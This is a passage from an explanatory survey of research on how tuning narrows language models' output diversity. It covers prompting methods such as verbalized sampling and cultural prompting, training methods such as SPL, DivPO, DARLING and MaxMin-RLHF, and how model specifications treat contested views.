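| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list achieved nearly all of the gain, so the probabilities added little. They mattered more for poems and stories.

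#### How much of the base model's diversity returns

One experiment used the poem prompts to measure the diversity of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model at successive training stages. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it was around 30% after both stages. After DPO, the model retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, compared with 23.8% with ordinary prompts.

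On this measure, changing the prompt recovered all of the further loss that DPO caused. No prompt in the test recovered the fall from 45% to about 30%, which had already happened by the end of SFT. Some of the missing diversity may not have been useful, since base models also go off topic.

The 66.8% is a share of a diversity score, not the share of the base model's poems that were recovered. The score can also miss repetition across requests. Six requests for five poems each produce 30 poems, or 435 pairs. If every request returned the same five poems, only 75 of those pairs would match, and the average over all pairs could still look diverse. Even with a high score, then, two people who send the same verbalized prompt could receive much the same list, although each would see more than one idea.

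Asking for several answers at once can also lower their quality. A language model judge scored answers from plain lists and basic verbalized sampling somewhat lower, especially when smaller models wrote them. Versions that added step-by-step thinking or several rounds of requests improved quality in larger models. The larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, verbalized sampling covered more of the correct answers, and nearly all responses were still correct.

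#### Several ideas from one session

A long list can become repetitive because each idea influences the next. Deng and colleagues call this fixation. They had GPT-4o suggest ten fitness products one at a time, with its earlier suggestions still in its context. If it suggests a device that tracks progress, for example, its later ideas may all involve sensors and tracking.

Giving each session the persona of a randomly chosen ordinary person made the sessions differ more from each other, but it increased fixation within each one. A second prompt reduced fixation by asking for short titles, then for changes that would make the titles more different, and finally for full ideas. Together, the two prompts produced more diverse ideas than human participants did. The researchers repeated the experiments with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to check that their conclusions did not depend on GPT-4o.

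Their measure counts kinds of product because embedding similarity can be a poor guide to how alike two ideas are. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while a model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope scored 0.71. The result is good evidence that a model can produce a wider range of products than it usually lists. However, product ideas are very different from contested opinions, and in the study by Murthy and colleagues, personas added less variety than irrelevant text did.

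### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compares two requests that sound nearly equivalent, asking a model to choose an answer at random according to stated probabilities and asking it to write the probabilities down. The table shows GPT-4o's answers when the researchers made the first kind of request 200 times at a temperature of 1.

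| Requested distribution | Answers produced |
|---|---|
| 70% A, 30% B | 100% A |
| 50% A, 30% B, 20% C | 98% A, 2% B, 1% C |
| Half 1s and half 5s, from the numbers 1 to 5 | 100% 1s |
| An equal share of each number from 1 to 5 | 94.3% one number |

The model took account of the instructions. It never gave 2, 3 or 4 when the prompt ruled them out, and its answer changed from A to B when the researchers swapped their probabilities. But for each distribution, it gave only the single most suitable answer. When the prompt stated no distribution, how concentrated the answers were varied more. GPT-4o chose 7 in 97% of requests for a random number from 1 to 10, and 42 in 78% of requests for one from 1 to 100, but G, the letter it chose most often, made up only 47% of its letter choices.

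A higher temperature cannot repair this. For some of the requests, the most likely answer led the next one by more than 14 units of log-probability, or odds of over a million to 1. Dividing that lead by the temperature $T$ gives the new log-odds, so a 70/30 split requires

$$T = \frac{14}{\log(0.7/0.3)} \approx 16.5$$

OpenAI's software accepts a maximum of 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

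Jang and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, answering A every time gives an error of 0.30. Across five targets, GPT-4o's average error was 0.52 when it sampled answers and 0.03 when it described the distribution. This contrast overstates what the model knows, because the prompt states the target and the model has little to do except copy it.

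#### Public opinion

A test on public opinion is more informative because its prompts did not contain the answer. The researchers took 100 questions from Pew surveys of Americans and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different personas. The combined answers had an average error of 0.46. When the model was instead asked once to describe the distribution of public opinion, its error was 0.22. Matching the personas to each survey's respondents did not help. On the 25 questions where the model's descriptions were least accurate, they still had a lower error than the persona answers, at 0.34 compared with 0.49.

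Jang and colleagues asked each persona the same question 50 times, and for 57% of the persona-question pairs they checked, the answer never changed. They treat this as a failure because their personas specify only six characteristics, such as age and party, and real people who share those characteristics disagree. Consistency would be a strength if each persona stood for one individual.

Varying the prompt recovered some of the missing disagreement. Randomly changing the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes to punctuation and spacing had no such effect. Some of the added variation was meaningful, because the gap between personas who leaned Democratic and Republican also moved closer to the real gap, and the correlation across questions rose from 0.57 to 0.68.

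Tuning makes the sampling problem worse but does not create it. Three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had average errors of about 0.20 when sampling from stated distributions, compared with 0.34 to 0.54 for their tuned versions. In OLMo 2, the error rose at every stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

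Software can get around the problem by making the random choice itself. The model lists answers with probabilities, and a program uses those probabilities to draw one. Zhang's team tried this method, called verbalized sampling, in simulated conversations where one person persuades another to donate to charity. With it, GPT-4.1 matched the real donation amounts about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on such conversations.

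A model can accurately report that 30% of a public holds a view without being able to argue for that view well, because its training data may have included reports of the same polls it is describing.

### Cultural prompting

Cultural prompting names a country and tells the model to answer as someone from there, which is close to asking it to describe a population. Tao and colleagues repeated their ten survey questions for 107 countries and territories, with prompts that told the model, for example, that it was "an average human being" born and living in that country. The model's position on the cultural map moved closer to the real population's for 71.0% of these places with GPT-4o, 77.6% with GPT-4 and 81.3% with GPT-4 Turbo.

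Eren and colleagues found that all five of their open models improved on average with the shorter prompt "You are a citizen of [country]." The table gives the average distance on the map between the model and each country, for some of the models in the two studies.

| Model | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 |
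| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 |

The averages hide large changes in both directions. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. Its distance from Finland, the country closest to its default, rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Switzerland rose from 0.45 to 2.48. The model was much less accurate when it answered as an average Finn than when the prompt didn't mention Finland. Taiwan started further away, at 2.40, and its distance also rose, so closeness to the default does not explain every failure.

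The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. Eren's team used software that repeatedly rewrote the instruction to reduce the distance for one group of countries, then tested the rewritten prompts on others. The best one cut Llama 4's average distance from 2.01 to 0.82, but none beat the plain sentence for Llama 3.3. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) found that asking a model to forecast how people in a country would answer moved it towards the real distribution more consistently than giving it a persona from that country or telling it where the user lived. This fits the evidence that models are better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it.

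Results also depend on the model. With Luther and Brown's questionnaire, cultural prompting improved GPT-5's match with the countries by 16.7% but worsened Llama 3.1's by 27%. Cultural prompting also made the results worse for France and Iran.

#### Values that do not carry over to decisions

Cultural prompting may work less well when a model has to apply a country's values to a decision. Dao-Sy and colleagues tested this with dilemmas about unavoidable car crashes, comparing models' choices with the preferences of people in 20 countries. They gave Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, a paragraph describing each country's values, based on the World Values Survey. The model's average distance from human preferences hardly changed, falling from 0.454 to 0.452.

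The paragraph may have been uninformative. Knowing how religious or trusting a country is does not show whether its people would save a younger pedestrian over an older one. Tao and colleagues, by contrast, asked about the same kinds of values that define the map.

Having Phi-4 answer as six personas reduced the distance to 0.364, and the team's full method, which combines four personas from each country with the model's earlier decisions, reduced it to 0.346. Little of this improvement seems to come from cultural knowledge. When the researchers gave their method the profile of a random or very different country, the distance rose by only 0.001 to 0.003 for one Qwen model and by about 0.02 for a larger one. Less extreme decisions score better, so combining several opinions can improve the score even if they come from the wrong country.

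### Training a model until it is hard to steer

A finished model that fails to adopt a perspective may never have been able to adopt it, even before tuning. Dierking and colleagues addressed this problem by starting with models that could take either side of a question, then training them towards one side.

They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, written by GPT-4 and checked by research students. Each question offers two actions from opposite ends of one of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. In one question about uncertainty, for example, the choice is between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of the model towards each end, making 12 training runs in total. They held back all questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

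GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 all went through SFT. The team also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. At intervals during training, they put three tasks to each model:

- choose an action with no perspective specified, which shows the default
- choose according to a stated pole, which shows steerability
- identify which action expresses a stated pole, which shows recognition.

A model passed on steerability or recognition only if it gave the right answer for both poles of the same question.

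#### The default moves before steerability falls

Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions early in the first pass through the data. Their ability to follow prompts for the opposite side declined later. After 48 training steps, Llama 3.1 could still be steered both ways on 27% of questions, down from 88%, and by the end of training this had fallen below 1%. The decline was just as severe on questions about work and family, which the training had left out, so the models had learned a general preference rather than a set of individual answers.

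The DPO runs show most clearly that tuning can shift a model's default without greatly reducing its steerability. The default moved almost completely to the trained side at every value of β, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. (The study reports the inverse, 1/β.) A developer could therefore give a model a firm default and keep most of its ability to take the other side, at least on these questions.

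For RLHF, the team added disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on some of the training questions. At the strongest optimisation, the model chose the trained side on 92% of questions when the labels were unanimous, 93% when they split 75 to 25, and 70% when they split 55 to 45. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the reward models still scored the majority's answer higher on nearly every question. With a nearly even split, they learned much smaller differences in score, which left less for RLHF to amplify.

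#### Failure to recognise or refusal to express

A model might fail to argue for collectivism because it can't recognise the collectivist answer, or because it recognises that answer but doesn't give it. The recognition task separates these cases because its prompt differs from the steering prompt only in the instruction. A model that recognises the collectivist answer but doesn't choose it when instructed to has failed to comply. If a model does neither, the failure looks like a lack of recognition.

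Most failures were of the second kind. Steering rarely worked on questions where recognition had failed, and only a small share of failures looked like refusals. The researchers then trained the 12 finished Llama 3.1 models further on recognition questions alone, covering both poles. The table shows the averages on test questions.

| | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
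| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Can be steered to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

In most runs, recognition training restored steerability without removing the default, but in one run the trained side's share fell to 35%. The recovery was fast and complete, which suggests that SFT had blocked access to the opposing view without erasing it from the model.

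The recognition scores may exaggerate what SFT removed. Random guessing would identify both sides correctly about 25% of the time, so a score of 11% means the model tended to pick the same action whichever pole the prompt described. A model that always chose the trained option would produce that result even if it could still tell the two poles apart. Dierking and colleagues also note that the recognition and steering prompts use similar words, so part of the recovery could come from practice on a closely related task.

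Written answers support the idea of a habit. The researchers removed the two options, asked the models to answer in their own words, and had GPT-5.6 Luna rate the answers from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balance and 7 meant full agreement with the requested side. When Llama 3.1 was asked to take the side opposed by its training, its average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. This was still above balance, so the model could argue for a view that it almost never selected from a list. Recognition training raised the average for both sides to 6.63, although in one run only 21% of the answers were usable.

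In a smaller experiment with Pew survey questions, researchers trained Llama 3.1 towards the majority positions of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. SFT reduced steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so a loss of recognition cannot explain the loss of steerability here. Even so, training on recognition questions raised steerability to 66%.

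#### From the experiment to ordinary models

Most of these runs used training data that was far more one-sided than ordinary preference data. Every example concerned the same value dimension, and every label favoured the same end of it. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually take about the same stance, so training on them would push a model much less toward any one view.

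The models were also trained only on multiple-choice questions, and the effect of β did not fully carry over to written answers. In the RLHF runs, written steerability fell with longer training, but it ended lower at β = 0.1 than at β = 0.001, even though the smaller β allows stronger optimisation and should have reduced steerability more. The RLHF multiple-choice scores are also less reliable, because the trained models gave the two answer letters less than half of their total probability on average. Each setting had only one training run, so it is unknown how much the results would vary by chance.

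Dierking and colleagues make no claim about how much steerability deployed models have lost, but they cite other work by Sorensen and colleagues, which found that released instruction-tuned models were harder to steer than their base models across a broad set of tasks. Dierking and colleagues' remedies include recognition training and a method that sets how often each view should appear, but they have not yet tested whether that method preserves steerability.

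## Training methods that preserve diversity

Prompting recovers some of the diversity that tuning suppresses, but only for users who know to ask for it. Several teams have instead changed the training so that ordinary requests get more varied answers. They have adjusted how heavily the objective weights variety, which answers training rewards, which groups' preferences count, and what share of answers each view gets. Most tested for variety in wording or content, which can increase without the model expressing a wider range of values.

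### Separate weights for entropy and closeness

Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method of Slocum and colleagues, splits the KL penalty into its entropy and cross-entropy terms, so that variety and closeness to the reference model each have their own weight:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on entropy and β is now the weight on cross-entropy alone. When the two are equal, the objective is ordinary RLHF. The best possible model is

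$$\pi^{*}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

With two answers, the formula now raises the raters' odds to the power $1/\alpha$ instead of $1/\beta$, so a larger $\alpha$ amplifies majorities less. At $\alpha = 1$ the raters' odds are unchanged, and the model reproduces population shares except for the reference model's remaining influence. The table applies the formula to the income survey at $\beta = 0.1$, assuming that the reference model already matches the survey and that raters choose answers in the survey's proportions.

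| Answer | Survey | α = 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher minimum wage | 55% | 99.998% | 99.5% | 58% |
| Education and job training | 20% | 0.001% | 0.4% | 19% |
| Universal basic income | 15% | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 14% |
| Lower taxes on the wealthy | 10% | under 0.001% | 0.01% | 9% |

Slocum's team call the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ a global temperature, because SPL's optimum is the DPO optimum with the probability of each whole answer raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$. Unlike sampling temperature, it never changes which of two complete answers is more likely. At β = 0.1, matching population shares requires a global temperature of 10. In their chat experiment, the team tried global temperatures of up to 11, but quality eventually fell as the temperature rose. SPL performed best at a setting between ordinary RLHF and population shares. They suspect that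 noise in the preference data is partly responsible, since a model that reproduces random disagreement also reproduces raters' mistakes.

A compromise setting such as $\alpha = 0.2$ preserves variety in wording much more than variety in opinions. If the reference model gives both options equal probability, a 51% preference for one of two synonyms gives that word a 55% share. An 80% majority view gets a 99.9% share, so the model would almost never express the minority's view.

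A chat experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. In all nine combinations, SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised sampling temperature, and in six it beat every sampling method tested. The downside is clearest in mathematics, where the table shows how often at least one attempt solved a GSM8K problem.

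| Method | Hard, 1 attempt | Hard, 128 attempts | Medium, 1 attempt | Medium, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.4% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 85.3% |
| DPO, sampling temperature 1.1 | 1.2% | 54.1% | 6.1% | 80.2% |
| SPL, global temperature 1.1 | 1.2% | 58.3% | 5.8% | 81.1% |

SPL helps when a problem is hard and the model can make many attempts. On a single attempt at a medium problem, its accuracy is about a third lower than DPO's. Its advantage on the hard GSM8K problems disappeared when the researchers used min-p sampling with both methods, which drops tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one.

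In a small test of opinions in the same paper, each model wrote 32 open-ended answers to each of 60 political statements, and GPT-4o mini rated how far each answer agreed with the statement. The ratings varied more for SPL at a global temperature of 2 than for ordinary DPO, and about as much as for DPO at a sampling temperature of 1.4. Some of the measured variation is noise, since GPT-4o mini rated one DPO answer at that sampling temperature as strong agreement although the text was mostly fragments. The test measured how much the stances varied but did not compare them with the views of any population.

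### Rewarding answers that are good and unusual

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss and changes which answers go into each pair. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, build the pairs as follows:

1. Sample a pool of answers to a prompt and score each with a reward model.
2. Set aside the answers near the top of the range of scores and those near the bottom.
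3. Prefer the most unusual of the high-scoring answers, and reject the most typical of the low-scoring ones.

Suppose seven of a model's ten doctor stories feature Dr. Amelia. If developers pair the best story with the worst, both may well be about Amelia, and training on that pair would not favor other names. DivPO would tend to prefer a good story about someone else to a poor one about Amelia, because a story without Amelia is more unusual. An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it contains rare words, or if a language model picks it out.

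In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct invented people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before further training, the model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 10,000 people per model and counted how many different names, cities and jobs appeared. DivPO produced up to 30% more diversity than the starting model and up to 45.6% more than DPO trained on freshly sampled answers, and its answers scored higher for quality than the DPO model's. On a story-writing task, DivPO raised diversity by 74.6%, with win rates similar to those of standard methods. Both tests measured variety in content, so they do not establish whether DivPO makes a model's values more varied.

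Every correctly formatted person earned the same reward, and when answers tie like this, ordinary training tends to favour the more common one. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) deal with ties more directly, for models that carry out tasks in several steps. When several actions lead to success, their method sets a target share for each by raising the reference model's probabilities to a power between 0 and 1. At the usual setting of 0.5, a 90/10 split between two successful actions becomes 75/25. Across two sets of puzzles and a simulated online shop, this gave the best combination of success and variety among the training methods they compared. The study tested variety in routes to a goal, not in wording or values.

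#### Multiplying quality by difference

DARLING, introduced in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), rewards a model for both diversity and quality. It samples eight answers to a prompt and multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the others that differ from it in meaning, as judged by a trained classifier. Suppose there were only four answers, all jokes about programming, and two of them played on the word "bug". Each "bug" joke would differ from two of the other three answers and keep two thirds of its score, while the remaining two jokes, each unlike the rest, would keep all of theirs. Because the quality score is multiplied, an unusual but poor answer still earns little.

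The team trained Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. In the table, AlpacaEval is a win rate judged by GPT-4o, EQ-Bench is a rating for creative writing, and the last column is the number of answers per prompt that differ in meaning. GRPO is the same kind of reinforcement learning, but with the quality score as the only reward.

| Model | AlpacaEval | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers |
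|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, starting model | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| After GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| After DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| After DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, starting model | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| After GRPO | 73.3% | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| After DARLING | 80.4% | 1,531 | 4.26 |

DARLING did not reduce quality on these benchmarks. Li and colleagues suggest that rewarding variety makes the model explore more during training, which helps it find better answers. The diversity benchmark is not fully independent of the training, because the classifiers used in each were trained on the same human labels.

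In one printed example, a user asks where to look first for a leather wallet and wants one suggestion without the reasoning. The starting 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but adds a long justification each time, which the user had asked it to leave out. The scores don't measure this failure to follow the instruction.

#### Numbered roles

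A model trained for diversity may give varied answers even when the user wants one dependable answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) avoids this by making diversity depend on the system prompt. During training, the model answers each request under six system prompts that differ only in a number, such as "You are role 3". Each answer receives a diversity reward based on its distance in meaning from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on five answers from the starting model. Penalties discourage the model from increasing this reward by switching language or writing overlong answers. Leaving out the role gives the model's standard behaviour.

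Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades, compared with about 18 before training. The method reached an embedding diversity of 0.482 and an effective number of answers of 4.4, compared with 0.274 and 2.86 for the strongest DivPO model. Average accuracy on seven general tests was 7 percentage points higher than DivPO's and 10.3 points higher than the starting model's. The embedding result is partly to be expected, since training rewarded distance between embeddings. Getting the variety requires running several roles, so a person who sends one ordinary request still receives the default answer.

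#### From varied content to varied values

None of the tests of DivPO, DARLING or numbered roles measured diversity of values, and there are reasons to doubt that these methods would increase it. All three can reward only what the model writes during training, a limit that the Community Alignment dataset addressed by prompting for candidate responses with different values. If a reward model fitted to pooled preferences scores the case for lower taxes poorly, that answer falls below the quality threshold and gets no reward for being rare. Six arguments for the same position, such as a higher minimum wage, could also get most of the reward for embedding distance if they are worded differently.

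### Serving more than one group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, replaces the average rater with the group that is currently worst served:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r_u$ is a reward model for group $u$. To find the groups without demographic data, the method assigns each rater to whichever reward model best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats. Each round of reinforcement learning then finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the language model for that group.

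MaxMin differs from proportional representation. Suppose each of two groups values its own policy at 1 and the other group's at 0. If the KL penalty is negligible, the worst-off group does best when each policy appears half of the time, whether the smaller group makes up 40% of the population or 1%. If there is also a compromise that both groups value at 0.6, the best model under MaxMin always gives the compromise. MaxMin can therefore make a model both fairer and less varied.

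The researchers tested it on three pairs of groups, using GPT-4 to simulate the raters and to judge the results by each group's standard. The table shows win rates against the untuned Tülu 2 7B for each group in the pair.

| What the two groups want | MaxMin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, groups 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert-level answers | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
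| Concise / detailed answers | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly answers | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin did at least as well for the larger group as a single reward did, so these results show no loss for the majority. But the simulated users in its training data appear to have been evenly split, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. The gains there are mostly one to three points, and each was measured on only 50 prompts, so many could be due to chance. It is also strange that one model would please both people who want answers for a child and people who want answers for a specialist. Some of the gain probably comes from general quality that both groups like.

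The groups differ in style, so the experiment provides little evidence about values. Simulated raters are also unusually easy to sort. The method placed every one in the right group by the fourth round, but the researchers had set the number of groups in advance.

#### A reward model for each country

Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization gives each country its own reward model. Oh and colleagues start from a general reward model and drop the training pairs on which it already agrees with the country's participants, which leaves about a third to a half of the data. They then weight each remaining pair by

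$$w = \min\!\left(1,\; e^{\,(r_{\mathrm{gen}}(y_w) - r_{\mathrm{gen}}(y_l))/c}\right)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the general model's score, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the answers that the participant preferred and rejected, and $c$ sets how steeply the weight falls. With $c = 1$, a pair that the general model scores the other way by one point gets a weight of 0.37, and by three points 0.05.

The table gives average accuracy for PRISM participants from seven countries. The last column covers only choices the researchers treat as country-specific.

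| Training data | All choices | Country-specific choices |
|---|---|---|
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filtered pairs, no weights | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filtered and weighted pairs | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| The same, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Filtering alone trains the reward model to contradict the general one, so it does worse than guessing on ordinary choices. Weighting fixes this but loses much of what made the model distinctive. The version with the best overall accuracy is only 1.3 points better than plain fine-tuning on either measure. Oh and colleagues do not consider a high score in the last column necessarily better, because it may indicate a biased model. Their caution is reasonable if the unusual choices are errors, but their data do not show how many are.

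This method was built for steerable pluralism, and its tests concern the preferences of people in different countries, not variety in wording. Those preferences may reflect people's values or only their taste in style. To use it, a developer would need to know or guess where each user comes from.

### Setting how often each view appears

With the methods above, the mix of views is a by-product. Stance-distribution matching makes it an input. The developer writes down how often each view should appear, and training then earns as much reward as it can while staying near that target. Dierking and colleagues add a term to the RLHF objective:

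$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi\,\|\,q)$$

The target $q$ gives each view its share, $p_\pi$ is how often the model expresses each view, and $\kappa$ is the weight on matching them. (The paper writes both weights as inverses.)

Suppose the target for two views is 50/50, the reference model is evenly split, and every answer expressing one view scores one point higher than every answer expressing the other. Under ordinary RLHF at β = 0.01, the lower-scoring view effectively disappears. With $\kappa = 1$, the best model expresses it in 27% of answers. Lowering β further hardly changes that figure, and raising $\kappa$ moves it towards 50%.

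Dierking's team prove that the new term changes only how often each view appears. Answers that express the same view keep the relative proportions that ordinary RLHF would give them. This should protect quality, but it also preserves any narrowness of style. For example, a model could divide its answers evenly between two policies but argue for each policy in the same words every time.

One language model identifies which prompts involve the chosen value, and another places each answer on a seven-point scale. Estimating the mix for every prompt would take many samples, so the software pools answers from all the relevant prompts. A model can then meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest. The researchers argue that the overall mix is what matters in deployment, but it is a weak guarantee for any single question. Everyone who asks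 about income inequality, for example, could still get the same view.

The team has run two small tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using free-text versions of the cultural-value questions from their steerability experiments. Each test rewarded one end of one value dimension and set a target for another dimension.

| Target dimension | Distance from target (KL), before | After | Share on the rewarded side of the other dimension |
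|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | 0.58 | 0.24 | from 43% to 97% |
| Individualism | 1.12 | 0.67 | from 82% to 91% |

The method moved the mix of values towards its target but did not stop the reward from shifting the other dimension. It worked less well for individualism, partly because many of those questions also involved indulgence, which the reward favoured. The study did not test variety of wording, and the same judge guided the training and scored the final answers. The researchers invented both targets, which gave the balanced midpoint a share of zero, so a model that met them would avoid the even-handed answers that Overton pluralism calls for.

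#### Learning from many distributions

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2025) teaches a more general skill by training on more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, from people's varied preferences to random numbers. Each training example describes a task and then lists several answers drawn from the same source, and the model learns to predict those answers. Training uses ordinary SFT, so the model does best by giving each answer a probability that matches its frequency in the source, instead of always choosing the most popular one. The model should then be able to match the answers of a new source when the prompt describes it or shows some of its answers.

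The researchers tested three families of models on datasets held back from training. Their method often improved on both the base models and the standard instruction-tuned versions at following a new distribution given in the prompt, covering more of the valid answers, and matching the proportions of human responses. The tests covered people's opinions and preferences as well as the range of outputs. Learning to match frequencies doesn't teach a model which answers people find helpful, so a chatbot would still need training for that. It is not known whether the gains would survive a later round of preference tuning.

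### Which disagreements a model should reflect

A developer who combines these methods still has to choose which disagreements to preserve, whose views to count, and in what proportions. Even SPL at $\alpha = 1$ only reproduces the proportions of views among the people who rated the answers.

Firm defaults are most justified where an answer can be wrong, because a model should not give a popular misconception as its answer even some of the time. They also matter for safety, because an assistant that refuses to help with a poisoning 95% of the time will help anyone who asks often enough. Consistency is also useful when no fact is at stake. A person who asks for advice twice and gets opposite recommendations may reasonably trust neither, and a company can't check a service whose position changes at random. Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default as a fallback if the context can override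 it.

The case for proportional representation is strongest on questions of value. Slocum and colleagues argue that as language models become an important source of information, always giving the majority's answer may entrench dominant views at the expense of minorities. A chatbot's default answer can reach hundreds of millions of people, most of whom never see the alternatives, whereas a newspaper with a strong editorial line competes with other newspapers. Giving each view a proportional share of answers keeps minority views in circulation, and the developer doesn't have to decide who is right.

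Each person still sees only one view, chosen effectively at random, and may mistake it for the model's considered judgement. The choice of population also changes the result. A view held by 10% of Americans may be the majority view elsewhere, and a global headcount would give small countries almost no influence. If developers exclude cruel views regardless of how many people hold them, they must still judge which views are legitimate, as they would under Overton pluralism.

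Separating facts from values doesn't settle the matter either, because a question like "should we raise the minimum wage?" involves both. Economists disagree on the empirical question of how a minimum wage affects employment, and how to weigh a lost job against a higher wage is a question of value.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents on how their models should behave, and neither company asks for proportional answers. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells the model to describe the significant views fairly when a topic has several, especially those with reliable evidence or wide support. On most moral questions, the model should give context, including different cultural perspectives, without taking a side. It should still say that clear violations of fundamental rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong.

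Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a mediator or civil servant who serves people across political divides. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. When asked, it should be able to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold. This reticence applies only to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people don't welcome the answer.

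Both documents combine a firm default on facts with something close to Overton pluralism on values, and under both the model should argue for a particular view on request. They leave the hardest cases to judgement, since people who disagree about an issue often also disagree about whether the evidence on it is clear. They also don't specify the share each stance should get, which a method such as stance-distribution matching would need.
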